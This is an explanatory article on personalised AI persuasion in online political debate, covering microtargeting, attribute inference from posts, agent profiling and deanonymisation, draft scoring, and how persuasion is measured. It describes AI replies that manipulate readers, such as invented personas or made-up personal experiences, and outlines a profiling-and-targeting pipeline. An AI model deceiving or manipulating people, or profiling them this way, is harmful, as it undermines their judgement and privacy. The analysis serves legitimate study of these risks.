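# Personalised AI replies in online political arguments: how persuasive they are and how they can manipulate

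## Persuasion, personalisation and manipulation: the background

Personalised AI persuasion means using a language model to change someone's opinion with a message based on information about them. In an online political argument, the message is a reply to something the person has posted, and the information can come from their earlier posts. The practice developed from microtargeting, in which campaigns use data about people to send them different political messages.

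In an invented example, a woman writes on a public forum that her city should drop its plan to charge drivers for entering the centre. She doesn't give her age or party, but in older comments she has mentioned her grown-up children, her irritation at council spending, and her fortnightly drive to the central hospital where her husband has treatment. A few minutes later, an account she doesn't know replies that hospital patients and their drivers would be exempt, and that the revenue would replace a planned rise in property tax. The reply doesn't mention air quality, the obvious argument for such a charge.

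That is a tailored (or personalised) reply. A generic reply would argue for the charge on its merits, with no information about her.

A tailored reply to a reader's political comments is produced in several steps. Software collects her comments, and a model turns them into a profile, meaning the set of traits, views and circumstances attributed to her, for example, that she is probably over fifty, probably conservative, and drives a sick husband to hospital. The model uses the profile to write a few drafts, and a person or another program selects the one that seems most likely to persuade her. Somebody then posts it, perhaps under a persona, an invented identity. She may change her mind, become more committed to her view, or never read the reply. Each step can go wrong on its own, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. Researchers ran a process of this kind on Reddit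 in 2024 and 2025 without telling the people who received the replies.

### What a language model does

A large language model is a program that writes by estimating which words are likely to follow the text so far. Developers build it using deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as learning from examples instead of hand-written instructions. Text passes through layers of simple connected units. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights. This process repeats over an enormous body of writing.

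While learning grammar from web text, a language model also learns what conservatives in their fifties tend to say about parking, and other correlations between tastes, slang and politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute the ease of modern profiling to this training, since older systems could learn such correlations only from specially collected data.

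Prompting means giving a trained model instructions in ordinary language, without changing its weights. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked an OpenAI model to "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". For the introvert's version, they changed the description to "reserved and quiet". A prompt can also be much longer and include a user's last hundred comments, their profile and directions about tone.

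Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as replies that had already changed readers' minds. This requires data and some technical skill, whereas a prompt can be written in a sentence.

### Microtargeting before language models

Microtargeting can only help a campaign if people differ in how they respond to the same message. If everyone responded alike, so that an argument persuaded a conservative driver as much as a liberal student, the campaign would gain nothing by matching messages to people and should send everyone its best message. The main theoretical doubt about microtargeting, which predates language models, is whether people do differ in this way.

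The best-known evidence in favour comes from advertising. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three Facebook campaigns that together reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers choose an audience by personality, so the researchers used Likes, which users give to pages or topics that interest them. An earlier app had collected users' Likes and their answers to personality questionnaires. The researchers used these records to work out which Likes went with which traits ("Stargate" with introversion, "Making People Laugh" with extraversion), then bought ads aimed at people associated with at least one Like on a short list.

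In the largest campaign, for a British beauty retailer, designers made five ads for extraverts and five for introverts, and the team showed both kinds to both audiences. Women who saw a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one, but purchases were rare in both groups, at roughly 15 and 10 per 100,000 women reached. Matching made no difference to clicks.

Comparing a tailored ad with a deliberately ill-fitting one also makes tailoring look more effective. Only the campaign for a puzzle game compared a tailored text with the company's ordinary one. The audience leaned introverted, and the tailored text offered "a puzzle to wind down with". The ordinary text, which began "Ready? FIRE!", was hardly neutral either. The install rate was 0.37% for the tailored ad and 0.32% for the ordinary one. That is a real gain for a company buying ads by the million, but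 it concerns people's choice of game rather than their political convictions.

A far more famous case, in politics, was the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) recount in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* how its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The firm folded in 2018, after several countries had opened investigations. By then the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had begun its own investigation, and in a closing letter to Parliament it described what the firm had actually done (ICO, 2020).

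About 300,000 people had used a Facebook personality app made by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic. The app also collected data about their Facebook friends, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan's company sold the consultancy data on about 30 million American voters. The consultancy matched these people to voter files and consumer records, scored them on partisanship and predicted personality, and grouped similar voters into possible audiences for advertising.

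The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica used familiar methods and mostly freely available software. Its predictions had some success for people whose data had trained the models, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The firm's own staff had doubts about them. The ICO thought the firm may have exaggerated when it advertised thousands of data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data.

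Sources disagree about the firm's role in the Brexit referendum. Simchon and colleagues say it was involved in the Vote Leave campaign. The ICO, which had examined the company's servers, found no involvement in the referendum beyond early enquiries about UK Independence Party data, and its account is better supported. The affair is strong evidence that a consultancy misused personal data, but very poor evidence that microtargeting works.

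Academic research had not settled that point either. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, review studies in which political messages moved people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways, as the theoretical doubt would predict. They also cite the most extensive evaluation up to that time, by Ben Tappin and colleagues, which found that targeting had an advantage, but only on some issues. Simchon and colleagues see the evidence as more favourable to targeting, citing a systematic review that put the correlation between message matching and persuasion at 0.17. This correlation is small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in outcomes.

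Whatever the benefit, tailoring messages took a lot of effort, because a campaign had to work out who people were and then have somebody write for each kind of person. Software had already taken over much of the profiling. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, an article on computing methods in psychology, describes how Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Likes of 58,000 Facebook users to predict traits such as political attitudes, correctly in more than 80% of cases. Personality was harder to predict, with correlations between .29 and .43 for the five standard traits.

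People still had to write each version of an ad and test it on readers to check that it appealed to its intended audience. Covering every combination of high and low on five traits would need 32 versions of a single ad. The 2017 campaigns targeted only two audiences at a time.

### What language models changed

A model can write the 32 versions in minutes. In the 2024 experiments, Matz and colleagues used one-line prompts to produce appeals for climate action suited to different moral outlooks. The appeal for people who value loyalty was about protecting one's community and country, and the one for people who value fairness focused on the harm to low-income communities. Simchon and colleagues had models rephrase existing political ads for readers who like novelty and for readers who prefer the familiar. They then used a second program to check that the wording had shifted as intended, so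 no human had to write or sort the variants.

Profiling became easier at the same time. Lee and colleagues write that work once done by data experts now needs only simple prompts. Their models predicted Reddit users' party allegiance from their recent comments, including comments on subjects other than politics. Inferring something a person has not stated from what they have written is called attribute inference. It allows a campaign to target one individual, whereas the Facebook ads of 2017 targeted everybody who had liked "Stargate".

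Unlike an advertisement, generative AI can also respond to objections. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the reasons why the technology carries new risks, since in a two-way exchange a system can adjust its approach to what the person has just written. If the woman replies that she doesn't trust the council to keep the exemption, the next message can address that concern.

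Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of getting a message in front of voters. They estimate that persuasion by language model costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A saving of between a quarter and a half is useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the steep fall in the cost of writing would suggest, because the cost of reaching people has not fallen as far.

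### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon, who studies the societal effects of AI at Oxford, defines persuasion in the good sense as changing people's minds by giving them "reasons they can inspect (and of course reject)". Manipulation deceives people instead of giving them such reasons.

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, give longer definitions, which they apply to a model's outputs. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is also likely to influence someone in these ways, but by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Older philosophical accounts often require that a manipulator intend to manipulate.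 These definitions depend on how the text is likely to affect its reader, so they can be applied without deciding whether a program can intend anything.

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" as an umbrella term that includes manipulation, while Simon contrasts the two. They also disagree about deception, which is central to manipulation for Simon but only one form of it for El-Sayed and colleagues, since someone can play on a person's emotions without giving them a false belief. The wider account, in which manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, suits political replies better.

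Tailored messages can fall on either side of this line. In the road charge example, the reply the woman received is rational persuasion if the exemption exists and the tax claim is true. It picked out the two facts that bear most on her situation, and she can look both of them up. The model could instead have used the same profile to write a reply posing as a wife whose husband died in an ambulance stuck in city traffic, asking the woman how she would live with herself if it happened to her husband. That reply would exploit the same hospital visits to argue for the same road charge, but it would rely on a lie and on fear.

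A third draft is harder to classify. It mentions the exemption but leaves out that it lapses after a year. Every sentence is true, yet the omission steers her away from what she would most want to know. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking as a technique that can manipulate, but they concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on exercise and also shames the client about their body.

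They rank personalisation as the least risky of the six mechanisms they examine. Picking reasons that matter to the listener is part of arguing well, and it is considerate to give someone with a history of burnout good reasons to take a break. The danger comes from combining personalisation with other mechanisms. For example, a profile can show who is prone to anxiety, and those people are easier to frighten.

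Honest argument can also lead to harm, so El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of influence from harm in the outcome. Manipulation involves harm in the process and rational persuasion does not, but either can lead to a harmful outcome. The woman might accept two true and relevant facts, support the charge as a result, and end up worse off even though nobody manipulated her.

### Three questions to keep apart

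Cambridge Analytica promoted itself as though a large database guaranteed clever messages, and clever messages guaranteed changed elections. Much commentary on AI makes the same assumptions. Whether a campaign has a lot of data, whether its messages are clever and whether they change elections are three separate questions that need different evidence.

AI persuasion raises three separate questions. The first is whether AI persuades at all, which experimenters test by comparing the attitudes of people who read an AI's message with those of a control group who did not. The second is whether tailoring adds anything, which they test by comparing a tailored message with a generic one from the same AI. The difference between their effects on attitudes is the tailoring effect. The third is whether AI messages change opinion at large, which depends on how many people read them, how long the change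 lasts and what those people hear from everyone else.

The answers can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. On a 0–100 scale of agreement, a generic reply moves its readers 8 points further than the control group, and a tailored reply moves them 9 points further. The AI clearly persuades, and tailoring adds 1 point. If one resident in a thousand reads the tailored reply and nobody else hears of it, average opinion in the city moves by 0.009 points.

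Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but that tailored messages had no overall advantage over generic ones. AI replies could still do harm without personalisation, because a generic argument that works on most people is powerful and needs no profile of the reader. A large effect among paid participants, who read what the experimenter gives them, is weak evidence of the effect on a forum where people scroll past. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part, and argues that winning someone's attention is difficult and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He therefore expects a range of bottlenecks to limit these systems for the foreseeable future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI manipulation outside experiments as documented but not yet widespread, and warns that it may grow as models improve.

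## From a posting history to a tailored reply

A sender has to know something about the reader to tailor a reply, but people who argue on public forums rarely describe themselves. Most of a profile therefore comes from attribute inference, which means guessing a person's traits from their posts. A reply built on the profile can't fit the reader any better than those guesses do.

### Guessing traits from ordinary text

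Suppose a commenter writes that she used to tape songs off the radio. She hasn't given her age, but few people under forty have done that. In a language model's training text, memories like hers appear near clues to the writer's age, so when someone asks the model how old she is, its most likely answer is "over forty".

Several weak clues can together support a strong guess. Say half of a forum's members are conservative and half liberal, so the odds that a member is conservative are 1 to 1. If she uses a phrase that is three times as common among conservatives, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. If she also uses an unrelated phrase that is twice as common among conservatives, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86%.

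A language model doesn't do this sum explicitly, and it isn't limited to counting words. Lee and colleagues used models to predict Reddit users' party allegiance, then looked at which words appeared in the texts that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified most confidently. Some were cultural, such as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Others, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", were about equally common among Republicans and Democrats, so the model must have used what people said about these topics or how they said it.

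Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could make such guesses without specially collected training data. According to *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024), the models in that study came close to human accuracy on real Reddit comments and needed much less time and money. They guessed eight attributes: age, sex, income, location, birthplace, education, occupation and relationship status.

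Staab's team could not publish its data for privacy reasons, so Yukhymenko and colleagues had language models play 300 invented people in simulated threads. They told the models to hint at these people's circumstances without stating them, and the models wrote 7,823 comments. Across 18 models, the invented comments led to the same conclusions as the real ones, and human readers could barely tell the two apart.

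Political allegiance is usually the trait that matters most for political replies, and Lee and colleagues tested that trait directly. Their first dataset came from Debate.org, a site where people argued set questions in rounds. It held 22,265 arguments by 3,511 users who identified as Republicans or Democrats. The second came from Reddit, where users don't state a party. The researchers chose 1,000 people whose comments were well received in r/Conservative and 1,000 whose comments were well received in r/democrats, and collected up to 100 recent comments by each. They then removed everything posted in those two forums, because those comments would have made the task trivial.

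They scored the guesses with a measure called F1. For Republicans, it combines the share of people labelled Republican who are Republican with the share of all Republicans the model identifies, and it does the same for Democrats. When the two parties' scores are averaged, random guessing gets about 0.5 and perfect guessing gets 1. From a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 0.619 and 0.534. These results are poor enough that a campaign relying on one text per person would misjudge more than a third of its audience.

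### Pooling many guesses

Accuracy improves when a person has written a lot, provided that the sender gives more weight to the more revealing texts. Lee and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. GPT-4o did no better than chance on the guesses it rated lowest and scored above 0.8 on those it rated highest.

The researchers compared three ways of combining the guesses, and an invented case shows how they can differ. A model reads five texts by the same person. It labels three of them liberal, with confidence 1, 1 and 2, and two of them conservative, with confidence 4 and 5. A majority vote makes the person a liberal. A confidence-weighted average counts conservative as 1 and liberal as 0, and gives

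(4 + 5) / (1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 5) = 9/13 ≈ 0.69,

which rounds to 1, so the person is a conservative. The remaining method takes a vote among only the texts with the highest confidence. Here that is a single text, and the answer is again conservative.

This last method did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, site and type of text. It raised GPT-4o's score on Reddit comments outside political forums from 0.606 per text to 0.799 per user. On Debate.org's non-political arguments, the score rose less, by 0.066 to 0.685, and the method used only about 30% of each user's texts. Most of what people post is useless for profiling, so accuracy depends on finding the few useful comments.

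The topic also makes a large difference. On Debate.org, people's arguments about religion predicted their party almost as reliably as their arguments about politics (0.742 against 0.750). Arguments about science and health were a little less predictive, at just under 0.7, and those about sports, music, fashion and films were less predictive still.

Pooling guesses can't correct an error they all share. If a model treats a fondness for pickup trucks as a sign of conservatism, forty comments by a liberal about their truck will only make it more confident in the wrong guess.

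The figures also make the method look better than it is, because everyone in the data was a partisan. The Debate.org users had volunteered a party, and the Reddit users were popular in a party's forum. The data has no separate category for people who support neither party, or for those who vote Republican but like road charges. The Reddit labels were also only a proxy for users' actual party, and five people who read samples of the users' comments agreed with the labels 85% of the time on average. On the other hand, GPT-4o is more than two years old, and current models are far more capable.

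### Starting from a username

The models in those tests read only what the researchers gave them, but a model that can browse the web can fetch the material itself. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*. They gave models only usernames on X (formerly Twitter) and asked for each person's age, gender, class and politics. Part of the test used 1,384 accounts whose owners had answered those questions in a 2018 survey.

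Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, were right more than half the time on every trait, except for o3 on politics. Gender was the easiest trait and politics the hardest. The models had three or four options to choose from, but some options were much broader than others, which makes scores above half less impressive. "Adult" covered everyone from 25 to 64, and the median participant was 33, so a program that always answered "adult" would have scored above 50% on age. "Moderate" likewise included people who had called themselves somewhat liberal or somewhat conservative. GPT-4o was also markedly worse at recognising conservatives than at recognising liberals or moderates.

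For the other part of the test, the researchers built 48 accounts for invented people and filled them with tweets written by GPT-4o. X suspended 21 of the accounts, which left only a name and a picture visible. The models profiled the suspended accounts anyway, and did about as well on gender and politics as they did on the working ones. That suggests they were judging people by names and faces and had got little from the posts. With so few accounts, none of the differences was statistically significant, but it makes sense that a profile relies more on stereotypes when a person has written less. Another model, from the French company Mistral, also guessed demographics, but when the researchers asked it to explain its guesses, it replied that it could not open individual accounts.

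### Profiling by agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, choosing each step itself and using tools such as web search. Agents suit profiling because a long comment history is mostly noise. People contradict themselves, joke, and mention what matters only in passing. Du, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* that giving a model the whole history and asking for a profile worked badly.

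Their system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among agents in a way modelled on how police profile offenders. One agent plans, one fetches comments in small batches, one extracts possible traits, and one compares them with the existing profile and resolves duplicates and contradictions. Every trait comes with a confidence score from 1 to 5 and supporting evidence, and the extracting agent may list up to three alternatives when a trait is uncertain. The researchers ran the system on 250 Reddit users, who had each written an average of 857 posts and comments. It worked 120 times as fast as human profilers, at a fiftieth of the cost.

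Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the inferred traits by hand. They agreed with every trait that had a confidence score above 3, and afterwards kept only traits that scored above 3. This tested whether the traits followed from the comments. The Reddit users never confirmed them, so a trait could pass even if the user had been lying or joking.

A profile can also combine several accounts. Many people keep a separate account under a pseudonym for things they don't want associated with their name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had models pick out identifying details from the text of one account, search for accounts with similar details, and then reason about whether the best candidates were the same person. In one test they split users' Reddit histories in two and tried to match the halves. In another they tried to link users of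 Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn pages. When 90% of the matches it declared were correct, the system found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

Some of the same researchers then studied how much an agent could find out about a person from public information online. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a dossier on a named individual, using volunteers as subjects. One dossier showed two relationships with overlapping dates, which, the volunteer wrote, "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". Another gave a home address that the agent had worked out from the letters and digits in a family's email domain.

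For comparison, the researchers hired three private investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, on matters such as family, relationships and where they lived. The scores come from *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the work. The investigators spent about four hours on each case and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16 and scored 78% for $70. It answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could answer.

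The investigators could use paid databases and AI tools, but they could not interview anyone or visit an address, which is a good part of what people pay investigators to do. The study also had very few subjects, only seven. The result applies to desk research, where the eighteenfold difference in cost is so large that the estimate could be well off and a substantial difference would remain.

About 140 volunteers received full dossiers, which averaged 12,800 words and cost about $100 each. The 89 who read theirs through and answered questions about it rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, yet almost 97% of them found at least one mistake. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false. These figures are consistent, because if each statement has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 separate statements would contain at least one falsehood 97% of the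 time.

Some of the agent's mistakes were comic, such as mistaking a family cat with its own Facebook page for the volunteer's sister. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the same work, puts the share of false statements that could do serious harm at 13%. It also describes how the researchers tried to mislead the agent by planting false details about one volunteer online, including an invented girlfriend whom they thanked in a paper's acknowledgements. The invented girlfriend raised the agent's costs by 5%, and the agent wrote in the finished dossier that the subject seemed to be practising mild, deliberate obfuscation.

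Hardly anyone would commission a $100 dossier to write one forum reply, since the dossier alone would cost more than Chen and colleagues estimate it costs to persuade a voter with a language model. Dossiers make sense for targeting a few influential people, such as a journalist or a local councillor. For ordinary commenters, a sender would use cheap methods that rely on guesses from their comments, so the errors that reach most readers come from these methods.

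### When the profile is wrong

An accuracy of 80% per trait sounds high, and it is about what GPT-4o achieved for party on Reddit. But profiles contain several traits. If a model guesses five of them, each with an 80% chance of being right and each independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Two profiles in three contain at least one error, and about one in four contains two or more. For the whole profile to be right 80% of the time, each trait would have to be right nearly 96% of the time. These figures assume that the guesses are independent. In practice, a model that overestimates someone's age will probably get their income and marital status wrong too, so both entirely correct and badly wrong profiles are more common than the figures suggest.

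A wrongly inferred trait needn't matter unless the reply uses it, but then it can do more damage than a wasted opportunity. For example, the model might notice that the woman who objected to her city's road charge mentioned a hospital, miss that she drives her husband there every fortnight, and conclude that she is a nurse. The reply then tells her that staff on night shifts will be exempt. This is no use to her, and it replaces the argument about air quality, which might at least have given her pause. She may also find it odd that a stranger mentions night shifts. She could conclude that someone has been through her old comments, or that the writer thinks all women who mention hospitals are nurses, and either thought would put her off the rest of the message. Experiments have measured harm from false personalisation.

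Compared with a generic reply, a well-fitted one increases agreement by *g* and an ill-fitted one reduces it by *l*. If the profile is right with probability *p*, tailoring helps on average only when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *l*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). With invented numbers, if a good fit adds 1 point of agreement and a bad fit removes 3, the profile has to be right more than 75% of the time. At 80%, the average gain is 0.2 points. A reply that needed all five traits to be right would do 1.7 points worse on average than the generic one.

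To reduce the risk of a poorly matched reply, a sender can tailor only when the model's confidence score is high and use the generic reply otherwise. Du's team similarly discarded every trait with a score of 3 or less. But many people then never get a tailored message, which reduces any benefit of tailoring across the whole audience.

### What a reply can be fitted to

"Tailored" covers several practices that depend on inference to very different degrees. In a low-stakes example, a city is considering opening its library on Sundays, and a man has written on a local forum that the wages would cost too much. The sender of a reply wants to change his mind.

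The crudest approach uses demographics. If the profile shows that he has small children, the reply might be: "It would give families somewhere warm and free to go on a wet Sunday." This treats him as a typical father, and the argument may not appeal to him if, for example, he spends every Sunday at his mother's.

Tailoring the reply to his personality changes the appeal but leaves the facts mostly the same. An extravert might read that he would run into the whole neighbourhood there on Sundays, and an introvert that he would have a comfortable chair and nobody talking. The 2017 beauty advertisements used this method. Personality is harder to infer than politics, at least from Facebook Likes, so the sender's guess is less likely to be right.

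Moral values are more closely related to political opinion. Someone who cares most about fairness could be told that people who work from Monday to Saturday help pay for the library but can never use it. Someone who prizes loyalty could be told that a town which looks after its library is looking after its own people. Both are reasons for the policy, and a thoughtful human advocate might well use either. It is hard to tell which one suits a particular person, because people seldom state their values and party affiliation is a rough guide to them.

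It is often better to answer the reason he gave: "You're worried about wages. The library could close on Monday mornings, when it's nearly empty, and move those hours to Sunday." He stated this worry himself, so there is no need to infer it, and he can say so if the reply gets it wrong. His earlier comments may help a little. If he once complained that the council never publishes its calculations, the reply can include them.

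This kind of fitting is a borderline case of tailoring, because any competent reply deals with the other person's argument, whether or not the writer knows who they are. A "generic" AI that reads the man's post is a stronger baseline than one given only the topic, so a study that uses it will probably find a smaller tailoring effect.

A community-aligned reply is fitted to the forum rather than to an individual reader. Where members like to see a point conceded before it is disputed, it might begin, "Fair point about wages, they're most of the budget. But the other branch tried this, and here is what it cost." A model can learn such habits by being fine-tuned on replies that did well in the same forum. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them, it is unusually clear which replies succeeded, because the poster awards a mark called a delta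 to any comment that changes their view. A community-aligned reply needs no profile of the reader, so a wrong profile can't spoil it. But where successful replies often draw on personal experience, a model trained on them may learn to make up experiences.

### Choosing among drafts

A model can easily write several replies, so a sender can generate a batch and keep the one that a second model, the scorer, predicts will be most persuasive. The scorer may rate drafts one by one or compare them in pairs. It may be an ordinary language model or one trained on past successes and failures, such as comments that did and didn't earn deltas, and it may or may not be given the reader's profile. The covert Reddit experiment of 2024–2025 used a pipeline of this general kind.

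How much selection adds depends mainly on how accurate the scorer is. Suppose the true effects of a model's drafts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points on a 0–100 scale of agreement. A perfect scorer would always pick the best of ten drafts, which would be about 3.1 points better than the average draft. If the scorer's ratings correlate with the true effects at only 0.3, the expected gain falls to 0.3 × 3.1, or about 0.9 points. Writing a hundred drafts instead of ten raises that to only 1.5. When the scorer is weak, improving it helps more than adding drafts, which also makes it more likely that the chosen draft has some feature the scorer overrates.

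*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles for Personalized Persuasiveness Prediction*, by Park, Park and colleagues (2026), examines how good such a scorer can be and how much a reader's history helps it. The data came from r/ChangeMyView. Each case had a post stating an opinion, a comment arguing against it, and everything the poster had previously written on Reddit (784 items on average, and up to 19,000). The task was to predict whether the comment had earned a delta.

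Most of those 784 items are irrelevant to any given argument. Earlier systems used the most recent items or a random sample, or summarised the whole history into a general description of the person. Park and colleagues trained two models to focus on the relevant items. The first reads the post and identifies what else it would be useful to know about this person. For a post on healthcare policy, that might be whether they tend to put individual freedom above the common good. The system then searches the history for items that bear on that question, and the second model condenses them into a short profile for the predictor.

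Nobody had labelled which old comments were useful, so the researchers inferred this from how accurate the predictions were. They had the second model write many profiles from different small sets of old comments and gave each profile to the predictor. Profiles that led to correct predictions became examples to imitate, and the rest became examples to avoid. An old comment scored highly if the profiles based on it tended to lead to correct predictions, and the first model learned to search for high-scoring comments.

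The researchers tried the system with three predictors and two measures, F1 and AUC. F1 here measures how well a predictor picks out the few comments that earned a delta, so random guessing no longer scores 0.5. AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful comment above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| What the predictor knew about the poster | Llama 3.1 8B (F1 / AUC) | Llama 3.3 70B (F1 / AUC) | GPT-4o mini (F1 / AUC) |
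|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the post | 0.346 / 0.568 | 0.328 / 0.654 | 0.253 / 0.642 |
| Old comments, unsummarised | 0.295 / 0.542 | 0.418 / 0.664 | 0.132 / 0.631 |
| A profile from an earlier general-purpose method | 0.257 / 0.578 | 0.314 / 0.635 | 0.083 / 0.617 |
| A profile from the trained system | 0.400 / 0.616 | 0.466 / 0.683 | 0.279 / 0.630 |

The trained system has the highest F1 score with all three predictors, and with the largest Llama model it scores 14 points higher than using no profile. The general-purpose profile scores lower than no profile with every predictor. Even an accurate description of someone can make predictions worse if it is irrelevant to the argument.

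AUC is the relevant measure for choosing among drafts, though, because the task is to put them in the right order. By that measure, knowing the reader helps only a little. With the best predictor, the chance of ranking the successful comment higher rises from 65% to 68%. With GPT-4o mini, it falls slightly, from 64% to 63%, even with the trained system's profile. GPT-4o mini's F1 score drops steeply with the other profiles while its AUC hardly changes, which suggests that those profiles mostly made it less likely to predict a delta and did much less to change how it ranked the comments.

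The trained search for relevant comments was also only slightly better than picking at random, scoring 0.621 against 0.608 on a scale where 1 means retrieving the most useful items in the ideal order. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from how the system writes its profiles. Park and colleagues also found that the most useful profile of a person varied from one predictor to another. An accurate description of the poster should help any competent predictor, so these profiles are perhaps better understood as notes that suit a particular model.

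Their predictors were modest by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model may predict more accurately from the same history. Ranking drafts is also harder than the task they set. The comments on r/ChangeMyView came from many people with different arguments and very different abilities, but ten drafts written by one model from one profile tend to be similar. A scorer that separates a good comment from a bad one 68% of the time will do worse when all the candidates are fairly good.

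## How persuasion is measured

A scorer trained on deltas predicts which replies earn deltas, and these may not be the replies that change minds. Researchers also measure persuasion by shifts in stated agreement, ratings of how convincing a message seems, signatures, donations, and the judgements of language models standing in for readers. A message can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

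### Asking people what they think

The standard experiment measures attitude change. Participants rate their agreement with a claim, read a message or chat with a model, and rate the claim again, while a control group reads or talks about something unrelated. The control group is necessary because answers change even without persuasion. People reconsider a question after being asked it, and those who gave an extreme answer on a whim tend to give a milder one next time. If agreement rises by 10 points among people who read the message and by 2 points in the control group, the effect is 8 points.

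Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, talking to a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points compared with watching an unrelated video. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, but the researchers counted only whether they supported the policy. This makes the result easy to understand, but a shift from strong opposition to indifference counts as no change, while a small step from indifference to mild support counts in full. Participants gave their ratings immediately after the conversation, so the figure doesn't show how long the change lasts.

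Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Evidence suggests this is a smaller problem than it sounds. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the measured effects. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US election, used official turnout records to identify participants who had falsely said they voted. People who lie to look good should also be the most likely to try to please a researcher, but the experiment changed their stated politics about as much as everyone else's. A demand effect also cancels out when researchers subtract the results for generic messages from those for tailored ones, provided it raises both equally.

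Paid participants read messages that forum users might scroll past. They can also state their age and party in a questionnaire, which gives the model a more accurate profile than it could infer from old comments. An experiment can therefore find a tailoring effect that would shrink or disappear if the model had to infer the profiles.

Some researchers ask people how persuasive a message seems instead of measuring attitude change. One person can rate several messages in a few minutes, but *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that a message can get high ratings without changing the reader's own view. Ratings can also rank messages wrongly even if the people who rate each message highly are the ones who change their minds. For example, if everybody rates one draft a point higher because it is witty, but the other draft changes everybody's views more, a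 campaign that relies on ratings will choose the less persuasive draft.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive participants rated a chatbot separately from its effect on their opinions. The 24 participants argued with the chatbot through a virtual-reality headset, and in half of the conversations it received readings of their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants were told about the readings, these raised the chatbot's persuasiveness ratings by 1.42 points on a seven-point scale. After they were told, the advantage fell to 0.33 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no clear evidence that the effect on participants' opinions fell as well. The sample is tiny, and the disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness could explain the lower ratings.

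### What a delta leaves out

Deltas avoid the artificial setting because posters have a real opinion at stake and aren't paid to read the replies. But a delta is either awarded or not, so it doesn't distinguish a small concession from a complete reversal, and it misses people who change their minds but would rather not admit it. There is also no control group to show whether the poster would have changed their mind anyway, or because of a different comment.

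The people who post on r/ChangeMyView are unusual too. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) describes them as self-declared open-minded people, and an argument that works on them may fail on somebody who never asked for one. The paper also cites Tan and colleagues, who found that early repliers are more likely to succeed and that the chance of success is close to zero after four exchanges. An automated account that answers within minutes could therefore earn more deltas than a slower person making the same argument, so a fair comparison must account for when each comment appeared.

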